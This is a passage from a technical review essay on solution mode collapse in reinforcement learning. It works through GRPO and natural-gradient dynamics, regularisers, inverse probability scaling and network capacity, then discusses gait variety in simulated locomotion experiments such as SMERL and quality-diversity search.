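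With unlimited training, though, A's probability approaches 1. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) give this result for any number of correct modes. If one correct mode starts out strictly more likely than every other, both the policy's accuracy and that mode's share of the correct answers approach 1. The logits of A and B rise at speeds proportional to $e^{z_A}$ and $e^{z_B}$, so $e^{-z_A}$ and $e^{-z_B}$ fall at the same speed and the gap between them stays constant. Since $e^{-z_A}$ starts lower, it can approach zero while $e^{-z_B}$ remains above it by that gap. A's logit then grows without limit, while B's levels off.

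The argument depends only on the direction of training, not its speed, so d'Aliberti and colleagues can apply it to Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, two algorithms for language models whose average updates point in the same direction and differ only in size. The theorem assumes that each mode has its own logit, that steps are tiny and follow the average update exactly, and that there is no KL penalty or entropy bonus. In a real network the modes share parameters, so an update that strengthens A may strengthen B as well.

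Standard GRPO samples a group of answers to one question. To get each answer's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. Because of the division, updates shrink more slowly as more of the answers become correct. If 15 answers out of 16 are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.06 before the division and 0.26 after it. If all 16 are correct, the group produces no update.

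When rewards differ, an early leader can pull further ahead of a better option for a while. Suppose A earns 0.9, B earns 1 and C earns 0, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The pushes on A and B are 0.156 and 0.036, so A's lead grows. But once C is rare, the average reward rises above 0.9, A's advantage turns negative, and B begins to catch up. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove that under exact gradient ascent every option with less than the highest reward eventually vanishes, and that initial differences decide the winner only among options tied for best. Sinha and colleagues' statement that the initial pushes determine which outcome wins is therefore too broad, although in practice training may well end before B catches up.

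An "option" can also be a whole way of behaving. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses questions labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, the model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on the A-labelled questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions labelled B. Alice and Bob weren't tied during this training, since Bob's refusals earned no reward, so the reward explains the choice. But the resulting agent is rigid, because training removed the behaviour that would have worked on B-labelled questions.

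### Can a bonus or penalty prevent it?

Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties, as long as the objective remains expected return. The condition takes back most of the claim, because adding a bonus or penalty changes the objective. With an entropy bonus of weight β, the push on each logit becomes

$$p_i\left(r_i - \beta \ln p_i - \text{average}\right),$$

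where the average is of $r_k - \beta \ln p_k$ over the policy's choices. A rare option gets a larger bonus than a common one, which works against A's lead.

In the three-option example with β = 0.1, the first pushes on A and B are 0.113 and 0.093, so A still pulls ahead at first. When the probabilities reach about 0.53, 0.37 and 0.10, the pushes are 0.037 and 0.039, and B has started to catch up. The pressure towards collapse fades as errors disappear but the bonus does not, so this policy ends with an even split between A and B. A KL penalty works the same way but pulls towards the reference policy's ratio, as the formula for its optimum requires.

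So collapse isn't inevitable under every regulariser. The evidence better supports Sinha and colleagues' warning that regularisers need careful tuning. In one of their experiments, an agent crosses a grid to one of two equally rewarded endpoints, with 35 paths leading to the first and 7 to the second. When trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus, the agent reached both endpoints early on but eventually went to the first almost 100% of the time. If it had taken every path equally often, it would have gone there 83% of the time, so the number of paths explains only part of the imbalance. The rest is consistent with the bonus being too weak to offset the feedback.

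### An update rule that preserves the ratio

The factor $p_i$ in the push comes from measuring steps in logits. Changing the logit of a rare option barely changes what the policy does, so the ordinary gradient gives that logit a small push. The natural gradient is an alternative that measures a step by how much the probabilities change. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives its softmax form, which for a single decision with step size η is

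$$p_i^{\text{new}} \propto p_i\, e^{\eta r_i}.$$

Options with equal rewards get the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities can't change. If we start again from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for A, B and C, one step with η = 1 gives 0.494, 0.370 and 0.136. C loses more than half of its probability, while A and B stay at 4:3. With enough steps, the policy reaches full accuracy with a 57:43 split between A and B.

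Both rules maximise the same expected return, with the same rewards and the same softmax policy, but one ends with A alone while the other keeps both correct answers in their original proportions. Maximising expected return therefore does not by itself make a policy collapse onto one of several tied options.

The natural-gradient rule corresponds to the replicator equation in evolutionary theory, under which two types with equal fitness keep their relative numbers as a population grows. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives this connection for softmax policies. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove that an ideal update that raises the reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy, also multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor.

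None of this protects near-ties. Under the natural gradient, the log-ratio of two options changes at a speed equal to the difference in their rewards, so an option worth 1 becomes 100 times as likely as an initially equal option worth 0.9 after 46 units of training time. (The abstract of Sinha and colleagues' paper says that log-ratios evolve linearly in the reward difference. That describes the natural gradient, not the equation in their theorem, where probabilities matter too.)

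### Luck in the samples

The updates described so far are exact averages. Real training estimates those averages from a limited number of attempts, so chance alone can make it favor one of two equal options.

Suppose A and B each have a probability of 0.35 and C has 0.30. On average, A and B receive the same push. But one group of ten answers might contain five As, two Bs and three Cs. Comparing each answer with the group's average reward of 0.7 gives A a push of 0.15 and B a push of 0.06. A is now more likely than B, so the next group will probably contain more As than Bs, and the feedback described above will increase A's lead.

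In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) used GRPO to train a simulated policy over a short list of outputs, three of them correct. When the correct outputs started out equally likely, the policy still collapsed onto one of them, and which one was arbitrary. When one started out more likely than the others, the policy collapsed onto that one. They also point out that an output gets harder to recover as it becomes rare. With 16 samples per group, an output with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.1% in fewer than 2%. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible, which is a fair description of most training runs, though a softmax probability never reaches zero.

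Sampling also adds randomness to the path that the natural gradient follows. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes this path as a steady drift towards better actions plus random diffusion. Only the diffusion changes the ratio between the probabilities of equally good actions.

Random changes to a policy tend to reduce its variety even when they favour no option. If a policy choosing between A and B picks A half the time, and an update moves this to 60% or 40% with equal probability, the average is still 50%, but the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.971 either way. From 60%, another such step leads to 70% or 50%, with an average entropy of 0.941 bits. Huang and colleagues prove a general version for a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, with every sample rewarded equally. The average update is zero, but the expected entropy falls, provided that entropy curves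 downwards along the possible updates.

They tested the theory by giving every answer a reward of −1. It predicts that entropy still falls on average, even though punishing common answers most often might be expected to raise it. The fall would have to come from rare but large drops, which they observed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting an average reward before each update reduces the noise, and in their experiments it also slowed the loss of entropy.

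This could plausibly explain the runs that ended with 2 in the experiment on choosing a number. A few lucky early groups could have put 2 ahead, and the feedback could then have widened its lead. Once every answer was in the right format, the reward had no further effect, and only the KL penalty could bring 1 back. Nobody has traced those runs step by step to check this explanation.

### Dividing the reward by popularity

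Sinha and colleagues' remedy is to cancel the factor $p_i$ by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. They call it inverse probability scaling. When computing the gradient, the program treats the probability in the denominator as a fixed number. Each logit then moves at the speed

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k.$$

When the policy's probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the pushes are now 0.2, 0.4 and −0.6, so B catches up with A. The policy stops changing when each option's probability equals its share of the total reward, which here is one half each for A and B. The proof also shows that, if no reward is negative, the policy converges to this point from any starting point.

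Unlike the natural gradient, the scaled method does not maximize expected return. If one option earns 1 and a hundred others earn 0.1 each, the final policy picks the best one only 9% of the time. The result also depends on where the designer sets the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward in the three-option example changes the scaled method's final policy from 50:50:0 to 40:40:20, but does not affect ordinary training.

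The program estimates each outcome's probability from how often it appears in a group of samples. An outcome that appears eight times in a group of 16 then receives the same total reward as one that appears twice. An outcome that doesn't appear receives nothing, so the method can preserve or rebalance only the outcomes the policy finds. Sinha and colleagues built this method into GRPO and tested it on three kinds of task.

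The first was a grid on which an agent starts in one corner, moves one cell at a time and collects a reward where it stops. The target distribution gave each cell a probability proportional to its reward. The two-dimensional grid has four equally good regions. GRPO concentrated on one, and the scaled version covered all four. Scaling cut the average distance from the target by 89%, from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, with sixteen good regions, it cut the distance by only 29%, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. Because this reduction is much smaller and the table reports no variation between runs, the evidence that the method recovers many modes at once is weak.

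FlowRL, a third method in the comparison, scored the same as GRPO on both grids. It is designed to match a distribution of rewards instead of maximising the average, but that spread-out target was evidently not enough to produce a spread-out policy here.

The second test used HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid answers, and a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The model had to propose causal graphs that fit some observations, block structures that match a view from above, or logical formulas that fit a partial table. Any valid answer earned 1. The results give the share of all valid answers that the trained model produced, averaged over five seeds:

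| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical formulas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These differences are large, and the first and third rows differ only in how the reward is treated. But the table has no row for the untrained model, so we can't tell how many answers GRPO eliminated and how many the model never gave. The gain also depends on the settings. The 43.9% for causal graphs, reached with groups of 16, is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and probability floor. With the same floor, groups of 32 gave 25.6% and groups of four gave 17.6%, hardly better than plain GRPO.

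The third test was drug discovery, with REINVENT as the baseline. With 10,000 evaluations, the scaled method found 7,371 distinct molecules with a reward above 0.80 and 1,580 above 0.85, while REINVENT found 5,695 and 418. On a version that restricted the chemical reactions and allowed 5,000 evaluations, the scaled method found 1,478 above 0.80 and REINVENT found one.

I don't put much weight on the molecule results. The baseline looks weak, because REINVENT found more than 5,000 molecules in GX-Chen and colleagues' similar restricted task, with twice the budget. The experiment also replaced REINVENT's learning algorithm with GRPO when it added the scaling, and the results don't include GRPO without the scaling. If nearly all the molecules in a batch are different, they have about the same estimated frequency, so dividing by it changes almost nothing. The switch to GRPO could account for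 much of the gain.

### Is the objective to blame?

Sinha and colleagues attribute the concentration on one correct answer to the expected-return objective. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute it to the optimisation dynamics, not to any difference in reward. Lochab and colleagues attribute it to both, saying that the objective does not distinguish between correct answers and that on-policy sampling then favours whichever one is already most likely.

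Much of this dispute is about wording. In all three, the softmax equation is essentially the same and tied answers earn equal reward. The paper by d'Aliberti and colleagues even uses both descriptions. Its informal explanation attributes collapse to two properties of "the objective", but one of them is that updates reinforce whatever the policy currently samples.

But one part of the disagreement matters in practice. If "objective" means the function that training maximises, blaming it implies that any method that maximises expected return will collapse. The natural gradient is a counterexample. Sinha and colleagues blame the probability that multiplies each reward in $J = \sum_i p_i r_i$, but the slope of $J$ with respect to $p_i$ is just $r_i$. The extra factor of $p_i$ appears only when the update is expressed in logits.

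Their remedy supports the same conclusion. If each reward is divided by its probability, the average is $\sum_i p_i (r_i/p_i) = \sum_i r_i$, which is the same for every policy, so there is nothing to maximise. The method works only because the program holds the denominator fixed when it computes the update. One can describe that update as fitting the policy to a target proportional to reward, but that would be a different objective from the scaled expected return.

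So when answers tie exactly, the narrowing is better attributed to the learning process than to the objective, and that process can be changed without changing the reward. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct mode the model finds and keep training on all of them equally, a method they also tested on language models. If the store holds $k$ modes, a mode with probability $p$ gets an extra push proportional to $1/k - p$. This stays positive as $p$ approaches zero, and they prove that with a constant amount of this replay, no stored mode can disappear. For near-ties, the objective explains more of the narrowing, because the slightly better option does score higher.

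### When the network can't represent the mixture

A softmax over three options can represent any split between them, but larger policies often can't represent every distribution. Dymetman (2026) argues in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that this can also cause collapse. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a very weak KL penalty, the ideal policy is close to what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the original model with its wrong answers removed and the relative proportions of its correct answers unchanged. If the network can't represent the filtered model, training has to produce a different policy.

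The policy that training favors depends on the penalty's weight, β. One policy scores higher than another if its gain in accuracy exceeds β times its extra divergence from the original model. In one of Dymetman's examples, three of five possible answers are correct. A broad policy that nearly matches the filtered model is right 93% of the time, while a narrow one that gives 88% of its probability to a single answer is right 98% of the time. The narrow policy's extra divergence is 0.78, so it scores higher whenever β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. If the network can't achieve both accuracy and variety, training with a weak penalty therefore sacrifices a lot of variety for a little accuracy.

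A language model can easily learn to reproduce one correct answer, because it only has to make each next token of that answer likely. Matching the filtered model is harder, because the model must get the probabilities right at every point where correct answers branch. Dymetman therefore expects that training tends to collapse the model to one answer, but calls this a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee.

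He illustrates it with a model small enough to compute exactly. It writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the sequence is correct if the first and last match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The model chooses each token by looking only at the one before, so it has forgotten the first token by the time it picks the third. This is what training by gradient ascent produced as the KL penalty got weaker:

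| β | Effective number of sequences | Most likely sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an effective number of about 7. This network must narrow somewhat to be accurate. Because the third token depends only on the second, a policy that never errs can pair each second token with only one first token. With three possible second tokens, it can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences. A bigram policy can stay closer to the filtered model, but it is then less accurate. The closest one by forward KL is correct only 39% of the time, barely above the original model's 35%.

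The network's limits don't explain the last step, from three sequences to one, because the network can represent a better policy than the one gradient ascent found. That policy writes 000, 111 and 222 in the original model's proportions. It is always correct and diverges less from the original model than a policy that writes only 000, so it scores higher at every positive β.

Dymetman reports further evidence for this from repeating the experiment with a network that can see both earlier tokens and so can represent the filtered model exactly. The network still collapsed when the penalty was weak. Starting training from a solution trained with a moderate penalty, instead of from the original model, greatly reduced the collapse, even though the objective and the network were the same.

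## Experiments in simulated locomotion

A simulated humanoid with 21 motors is too large a problem to solve by hand, unlike a softmax over three options, so locomotion researchers train an agent, change one thing and train again. Most of their experiments reward forward progress, with small penalties for effort or for drifting off course.

### Changing the seed

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, ran an unusually large test of how much the seed matters. Their policy is a single matrix $M$, which multiplies the state to give the action. In each round, the program draws random changes $\delta_k$ to the matrix, tries adding and subtracting each one, and moves the matrix towards the version that earned more:

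$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\left(r_k^{+}-r_k^{-}\right)\delta_k.$$

Here $r_k^{+}$ and $r_k^{-}$ are the returns from adding and subtracting $\delta_k$, $b$ is the number of changes used, $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of those returns, and $\alpha$ sets the step size.

The researchers trained six standard simulated bodies with 100 seeds each. On the humanoid, different seeds led to many gaits, including hopping on one leg, walking backwards and moving in a swirl. The paper does not report how many gaits there were or how each one scored. At least 75 of the 100 seeds reached an average reward of 6,000, while the best humanoid from the earlier tuning runs averaged 11,600. The 6,000 threshold is modest, because a humanoid that stands still for the whole attempt receives almost 5,000.

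The odd gaits came from seeds that trained slowly. Mania and colleagues attribute some of the slow runs to local optima, meaning ways of moving that no small change improves even though a better one exists. So these gaits probably weren't tied with the best ones for reward. All 100 runs had the same reward and started from the same matrix of zeros, so the different results came from chance, both in the changes the program tried and in the simulator. Each trained policy is deterministic by design, so it repeats itself, and all the variety is between runs.

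Heess, TB and colleagues had already seen something similar with neural networks in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017). Their humanoids behaved very differently from seed to seed. Some variants learned more slowly or ended with lower scores, which suggests local optima, but others did equally well and look like real alternatives. Behaviour varied much less in their two simpler bodies, a flat two-legged walker with 6 motors and a quadruped with 8. One plausible reason is that the humanoid's extra joints give it more ways to earn the same reward, though the rewards also differed slightly between bodies.

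### Changing the terrain

Heess and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a simple reward could produce complex skills if the surroundings were rich enough. They rewarded speed along the track and built a new obstacle course for every attempt, with hurdles, gaps, hills, walls or floating platforms. The policy's input included the height of the ground ahead.

The planar walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself, leap gaps and crouch under platforms. The quadruped learned to climb some obstacles and walk around others, and the humanoid learned to cross gaps and weave between walls. The reward had no terms for jumping, crouching or turning.

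A single policy trained with one reward can produce several behaviours if different situations call for them. This suggests that such a policy need not be rigid, but it may still be repetitive. A policy that always jumps hurdles and always ducks under platforms has only one response to each obstacle.

Heess and colleagues also tested whether hurdle training helped with unfamiliar problems. They trained walkers and quadrupeds on either flat ground or hurdles, then changed the friction, roughened or tilted the ground, or altered motor strength. The policies couldn't sense these changes directly. Those trained on hurdles did notably better in some tests. The comparison used representative policies rather than averages over many seeds, so it is better evidence of a general trend than of the size of the effect.

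In *Bridge the Gap*, Stasica, Bick and colleagues (2025) trained a quadruped robot in simulation on either a rigid bridge or one that moved up and down, then tested the policies on a real bridge. When the bridge moved, policies trained on the rigid one did significantly worse, and one drifted so far sideways that it would have walked off the edge in under ten seconds. But policies trained on the moving bridge drifted sideways when the bridge was still. Training on varied ground therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour on every kind of ground, even easy ground.

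Varied terrain doesn't guarantee varied gaits either. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) trained a quadruped on slopes, stairs, gaps, rough ground and blocks without constraining how it coordinated its legs. It learned to cross them using a pattern similar to one type of gallop. They report that policies that learn to choose a gait and to move at the same time typically converge to a single gait, but they don't say how many runs they base this on.

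### Changing the starting position

Philipp, López and Triesch (2026) studied a different movement, rolling from back to front, in *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model*. Their simulated infant, MIMo, has 46 controllable joint movements. They trained 36 models with the body of a 9-month-old and 18 with each of three younger bodies (1, 3 and 6 months). Every attempt began with the limbs in slightly different positions.

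The number $\rho$ describes which way the torso and pelvis face, from −1 (face up) to 1 (face down). MIMo receives a reward of 500 for reaching $\rho = 0.95$. Until then, its reward at each step is 100 times the change in $\rho$, minus a small penalty for effort. Rolling left raises $\rho$ exactly as much as rolling right, so a locomotion task is unlikely to offer two options closer in reward.

Each model rolled to only one side. Philipp and colleagues consider this an expected result of PPO, their training algorithm, which improves a policy in small steps. The reward can't explain the one-sidedness because it is the same for both sides. The network could also have represented a policy that rolls left from some starting positions and right from others. The most likely cause is therefore the learning process, in which early success on one side leads to more practice on that side.

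The models were less uniform in how they moved their limbs. Philipp and colleagues sorted the rolls into six patterns used in research on real infants, based on which arms and legs stay still and which move with the torso or after it. Across 100 starts, fewer than 20% of the 6- and 9-month models used exactly one pattern, and most used at least two. The mix of patterns resembled that of real infants. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, every comparison was below 0.3.

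The researchers tested the models without randomness in the actions, so the same start would have produced the same roll every time. The variety therefore came from the starting positions. It's less clear that the models were choosing a suitable pattern for each start, because the researchers couldn't match patterns to starting positions.

The sorting rule may also exaggerate the variety. A limb counts as still if its average speed is below 300 mm per second during an 83-millisecond window, so two almost identical rolls can fall into different patterns if an arm moves at 290 in one and 310 in the other. (Studies of real infants use a slower threshold and a longer window, but MIMo rolls about six times as fast as they do.)

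### Changing the reward

To test whether the reward determines the gait, an experimenter needs an agent that can already perform several gaits. To build one, Bellegarda and Ijspeert first linked the legs through four oscillators, one per leg, and imposed one of 11 gaits by fixing the timing between the oscillators. They trained a single policy to move with all 11, using the same reward for each. The policy controlled variables such as step length, step frequency and body height. They then froze this policy and trained a small network to choose among the gaits, with a different reward for each criterion.

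They first compared the gaits without the selector, using 100 simulated robots for each of the 140 combinations of seven terrains, five difficulty levels and four speeds. Every gait was best, or within 5% of the best, on at least one criterion in at least one combination. Even the pronk, in which all four legs push off together, kept the body steadiest in a few tests on stairs.

| Criterion | Gaits that did best | Gait used only by this selector |
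| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | Walks, amble and pace on easy ground; bounds and gallops over wide gaps; trot in about 25% of combinations | Lateral sequence walk |
| Steadiness of the body | Trot in more than half of combinations | Trot |
| Smoothness of the joints | Bounds and gallops over wide gaps; small differences on most other ground | Amble |

The last column comes from a separate test on an obstacle course, where each selector did better than the other two on its own criterion. The three gaits in that column appeared mainly on fairly flat ground. At higher speeds, the selectors used them less of the time and used bounding gaits more, in which the two front legs move together and the two back legs move together.

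This is good evidence that the reward can determine which gait an agent uses, because the selectors shared the same frozen policy and differed only in their rewards. Reversing some of the rewards changed the choice again. For example, selectors trained to maximise quantities such as joint acceleration often chose the pronk. But each selector chose from 11 ready-made gaits, so the experiment doesn't show that changing the reward would make an agent discover a new gait.

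Bellegarda and Ijspeert also argue that learning without an imposed gait gets stuck in local optima, because their quadruped trained this way usually did worse on energy and steadiness than the best imposed gait. I find this less convincing. Its reward was a weighted sum dominated by following the commanded speed and staying on course, so its policy could have been close to the best for that sum while doing poorly on energy alone. It did have the smoothest joint motion in most conditions. The comparison also sets one policy against the best of 11 gaits in each condition. Comparing total training reward would be a better test.

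Stasica and colleagues tried to produce specific gaits by adding a reward term that penalised leg timings that didn't fit whichever gait was chosen, a trot, a pace or a bound. A default reward and a "free" version with no constraint on timing brought the number of styles to five. They trained each style under three bridge conditions, for 15 policies in all. They left the gait terms out of the scores so that they could compare the policies fairly.

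The free and default styles were the easiest to learn, and the default looked much like a trot. Pace and bound scored considerably lower. At high speeds, though, the imposed trot did better than the free and default styles, so a policy left free didn't always learn the best available gait.

Stasica and colleagues also tried to train a pronk, but the robot went back to a more stable, trot-like gait during learning. Bellegarda and Ijspeert got a pronk by fixing the timing of the legs directly, although they found that the policy could override the intended gait when the links between the oscillators were weak. The two studies used different robots and rewards, and Stasica and colleagues trained each policy with only one seed. Still, the comparison suggests that rewarding an unusual gait may not be enough if learning keeps leading back to an easier one.

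### A bonus for being recognisably different

Instead of naming the behaviours they want, designers can reward an agent for having several. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, introduced a method called SMERL that does this while keeping performance high. The policy receives an extra input, a code $z$, which in the main experiments takes one of five values. Training works as follows:

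1. Train an ordinary agent and record its return, $R$, as an estimate of the best possible.
2. At the start of each attempt, pick a code at random and keep it until the end.
3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to guess the code from the states the agent visits.
4. If the attempt's return is within a set margin of $R$, add a bonus at each step for being easy to recognise. Otherwise, use only the task reward.

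The bonus is $\ln q(z\mid s) - \ln p(z)$, where $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct code and $p(z)$ is 1/5. If the discriminator can only guess, the bonus is zero. If it gives the correct code a probability of 90%, the bonus is $\ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50$, and if it is certain, the bonus is 1.61. The agent can get a larger bonus by behaving differently under each code, but only while it still does the task well.

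In a simple navigation task, SMERL's six codes produced six distinct paths to the goal. SAC, the ordinary algorithm on which SMERL builds, took nearly straight paths under every code, even though its objective includes an entropy bonus for varied actions. SAC's solution was better because the straight path was the shortest.

Kumar and colleagues then trained a running "cheetah", a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper, and tested them with obstacles, sudden pushes and failing motors. SMERL tried each of its five behaviours once and kept the best. The table shows the returns under pushes of different strengths, from one seed:

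| Test | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 | Code 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, no push | 664 | 658 | 613 | 630 | 631 |
| Hopper, push of 90 | 191 | 547 | 633 | 605 | 635 |
| Walker, no push | 894 | 855 | 794 | 854 | 856 |
| Walker, push of 50 | 788 | 19 | 381 | 656 | 185 |
| Walker, push of 90 | 35 | 39 | 30 | 122 | 3 |

Having alternative behaviours helped the hopper most clearly. The behaviour that was best in normal conditions lost most of its return under a strong push, while another lost nothing. The walker benefited less, since code 1 was still best at a push of 50 and every behaviour failed at 90. Alternatives didn't help the cheetah with obstacles, because code 5 was best at every obstacle height and also with no obstacle.

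An agent with five behaviours also gets five tries, which could make it look robust even if the bonus did nothing. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tested an ordinary SAC agent with five codes and the same testing procedure, but no bonus. Across three bodies, three kinds of disturbance and three seeds, SMERL was consistently at least as robust as this agent. This is evidence that the bonus improved robustness, because both agents had the same network and number of tries. One weakness is that Kumar and colleagues chose SMERL's settings using one of the cheetah's obstacle tests. Another is that adding the bonus all the time, even during poor attempts, worked better than SMERL for the walker with failing motors.

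### Quality-diversity search

With SMERL, the designer must fix the number of behaviours in advance. Quality-diversity search instead looks for a large collection of policies. The designer chooses a few measurements of behaviour, such as how often each foot touches the ground, and divides the possible values into cells. The search keeps the highest-scoring policy it has found in each cell. It can keep both a slow hop and a fast run, since they belong to different cells and their scores aren't compared.

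The result depends on the measurements. If they describe only the feet, the search may miss differences in how the agent uses its arms. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, derive the measurements automatically from the states and actions that a policy produces. Their method first summarises a policy's behaviour over $n$ attempts as

$$\psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t^j,a_t^j),$$

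where $\phi$ turns a state and action into a list of numbers using randomly chosen cosine waves, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Two policies that tend to visit the same states and take the same actions get similar summaries. The method then finds the directions in which the summaries vary most, giving more weight to better policies, and uses those directions to define the cells. An evolutionary algorithm samples new policies, places them in cells and shifts its sampling towards policies that improved the collection. From time to time, the program recalculates the directions.

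Hedayatian and Nikolaidis measured variety with the Vendi score, an effective number of different policies. Two policies that behave almost identically count as little more than one. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Body | AutoQD | Search with hand-made measurements | SMERL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 72.4 | 39.5 | 1.3 |
| Half-cheetah | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Hopper | 4.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
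| Swimmer | 16.9 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Walker | 8.4 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| Bipedal walker | 12.2 | 1.6 | 5.5 |

These numbers are somewhat biased towards AutoQD, because the score compares policies using summaries similar to those AutoQD uses to search. SMERL also trains a fixed number of behaviours, which limits its effective number. AutoQD still came first on all six bodies under a second score, based on hand-made measurements, but that score adds up the returns of every policy in the collection, which favours large collections.

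More variety didn't always mean better policies. Many of AutoQD's half-cheetahs slid slowly using tiny joint movements. Weighting for return lowered AutoQD's effective number to 1.35, below SMERL's 1.78.

Variety also didn't reliably predict robustness. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis changed the friction in the bipedal walker task and measured how well the best policy in each collection performed. AutoQD scored 1,430. DvD-ES, a method that evolves a small group of policies together, scored 1,204 even though its effective number was only 1.06. SMERL, with an effective number of 5.5, scored 496. AutoQD's lead fits the idea that variety helps, but the other two results suggest that the quality of the individual policies matters at least as much. The methods also use different learning algorithms, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety.

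### Rewarding survival or future options

Some locomotion tasks also reward the agent for staying upright. The humanoid used by Mania and colleagues earns 5 points for every step it doesn't fall, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns 5,000, minus a small penalty for effort. When they trained with this bonus, their method found policies that stood still. An agent learning to walk falls at first, and each fall ends the attempt and forfeits the remaining points. The researchers removed the bonus during training so that the agents would learn to move.

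The bonus rewarded standing, but standing wasn't the best policy, since Mania and colleagues' best humanoid later scored 11,600 with the bonus included. The narrow behaviour came from the reward and the learning process together. Mania and colleagues suggest that the bonus does less harm to policies with random actions, because the randomness keeps the body moving anyway.

A very different objective is to maximise the occupancy of action-state paths, an idea known as the maximum occupancy principle. The agent receives no reward for moving, reaching a goal or even staying alive. Instead, it tries to make its future sequence of actions and states as varied as possible:

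$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(-\alpha\log_2 \pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\beta\log_2 p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\right)\right].$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the agent's actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable their consequences are. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each term.

A small example shows how this differs from a survival reward. Suppose an upright agent can lean left, lean right or fall. Leaning keeps it upright, and falling leaves it with no further choices. Take a discount factor of 0.99, and let $\alpha$ be 1. (The second term is zero here because each action has a certain result.)

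| Policy | Return with 1 point per upright step | Occupancy objective, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always lean left | 100 | 0 |
| Choose left or right by a fair coin | 100 | 100 |
| Fall at once | 0 | 0 |

The survival reward here counts only steps that end upright. The first two policies earn the same survival reward, so training could end with either. The occupancy objective strongly favours the coin. It also discourages falling, because a fallen agent has no more options. The best policy under this objective falls with a probability of only about 1 in 10³⁰ per step.

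An agent with a survival reward and a small entropy bonus would also choose evenly between left and right, but the occupancy agent stays upright without being rewarded for it. However, nothing in its objective makes it run forward, and it may satisfy the objective with small, pointless movements. Its varied behaviour also isn't evidence of whether ordinary reward maximisation causes narrowness, because the agent is directly optimising for variety.

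### The limits of a Gaussian policy

Heess and colleagues used a Gaussian policy. SMERL, the infant model and both quadruped studies relied on SAC or PPO, whose standard versions for continuous actions also use Gaussian policies. Mania and colleagues used a policy that outputs a single action. None of these experiments changed the form of the output while holding the reward and the learning process fixed, so we can't tell from them how much of the narrowness comes from the architecture.

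The infant could face the same problem as an ant whose Gaussian is centred on the block. Suppose a joint command of −1 starts a roll to the left and +1 starts a roll to the right. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation as an even mixture of the two puts about 38% of its commands between −0.5 and 0.5, where the infant might only rock in place.

A Gaussian policy can still take two routes from the same start if it has time. A random first movement might tip the infant slightly to the left, and the network can then respond to the tilt by continuing left. On another attempt, the first movement might tip it right. This works if hesitating does little harm, as may be true for an infant lying on its back, but not for a robot about to run into a block.

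Removing the randomness from an agent's actions before testing can hide this kind of variety. Both Philipp and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues did this, and Kumar and colleagues found that using the average action did not reduce performance.

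## Experiments that change the policy architecture

Several research groups have compared Gaussian policies with more flexible ones on tasks that have two or more good solutions. Most also changed other parts of training, so it helps to first work out what a Gaussian policy does when two opposite actions are equally good.

### One bell curve and two goals

Suppose an agent stands at 0 on a line, with goals at −1 and +1, and makes a single move $a$. The reward peaks at each goal:

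$$r(a) = e^{-(a-1)^2/2w^2} + e^{-(a+1)^2/2w^2}, \qquad w = 0.3.$$

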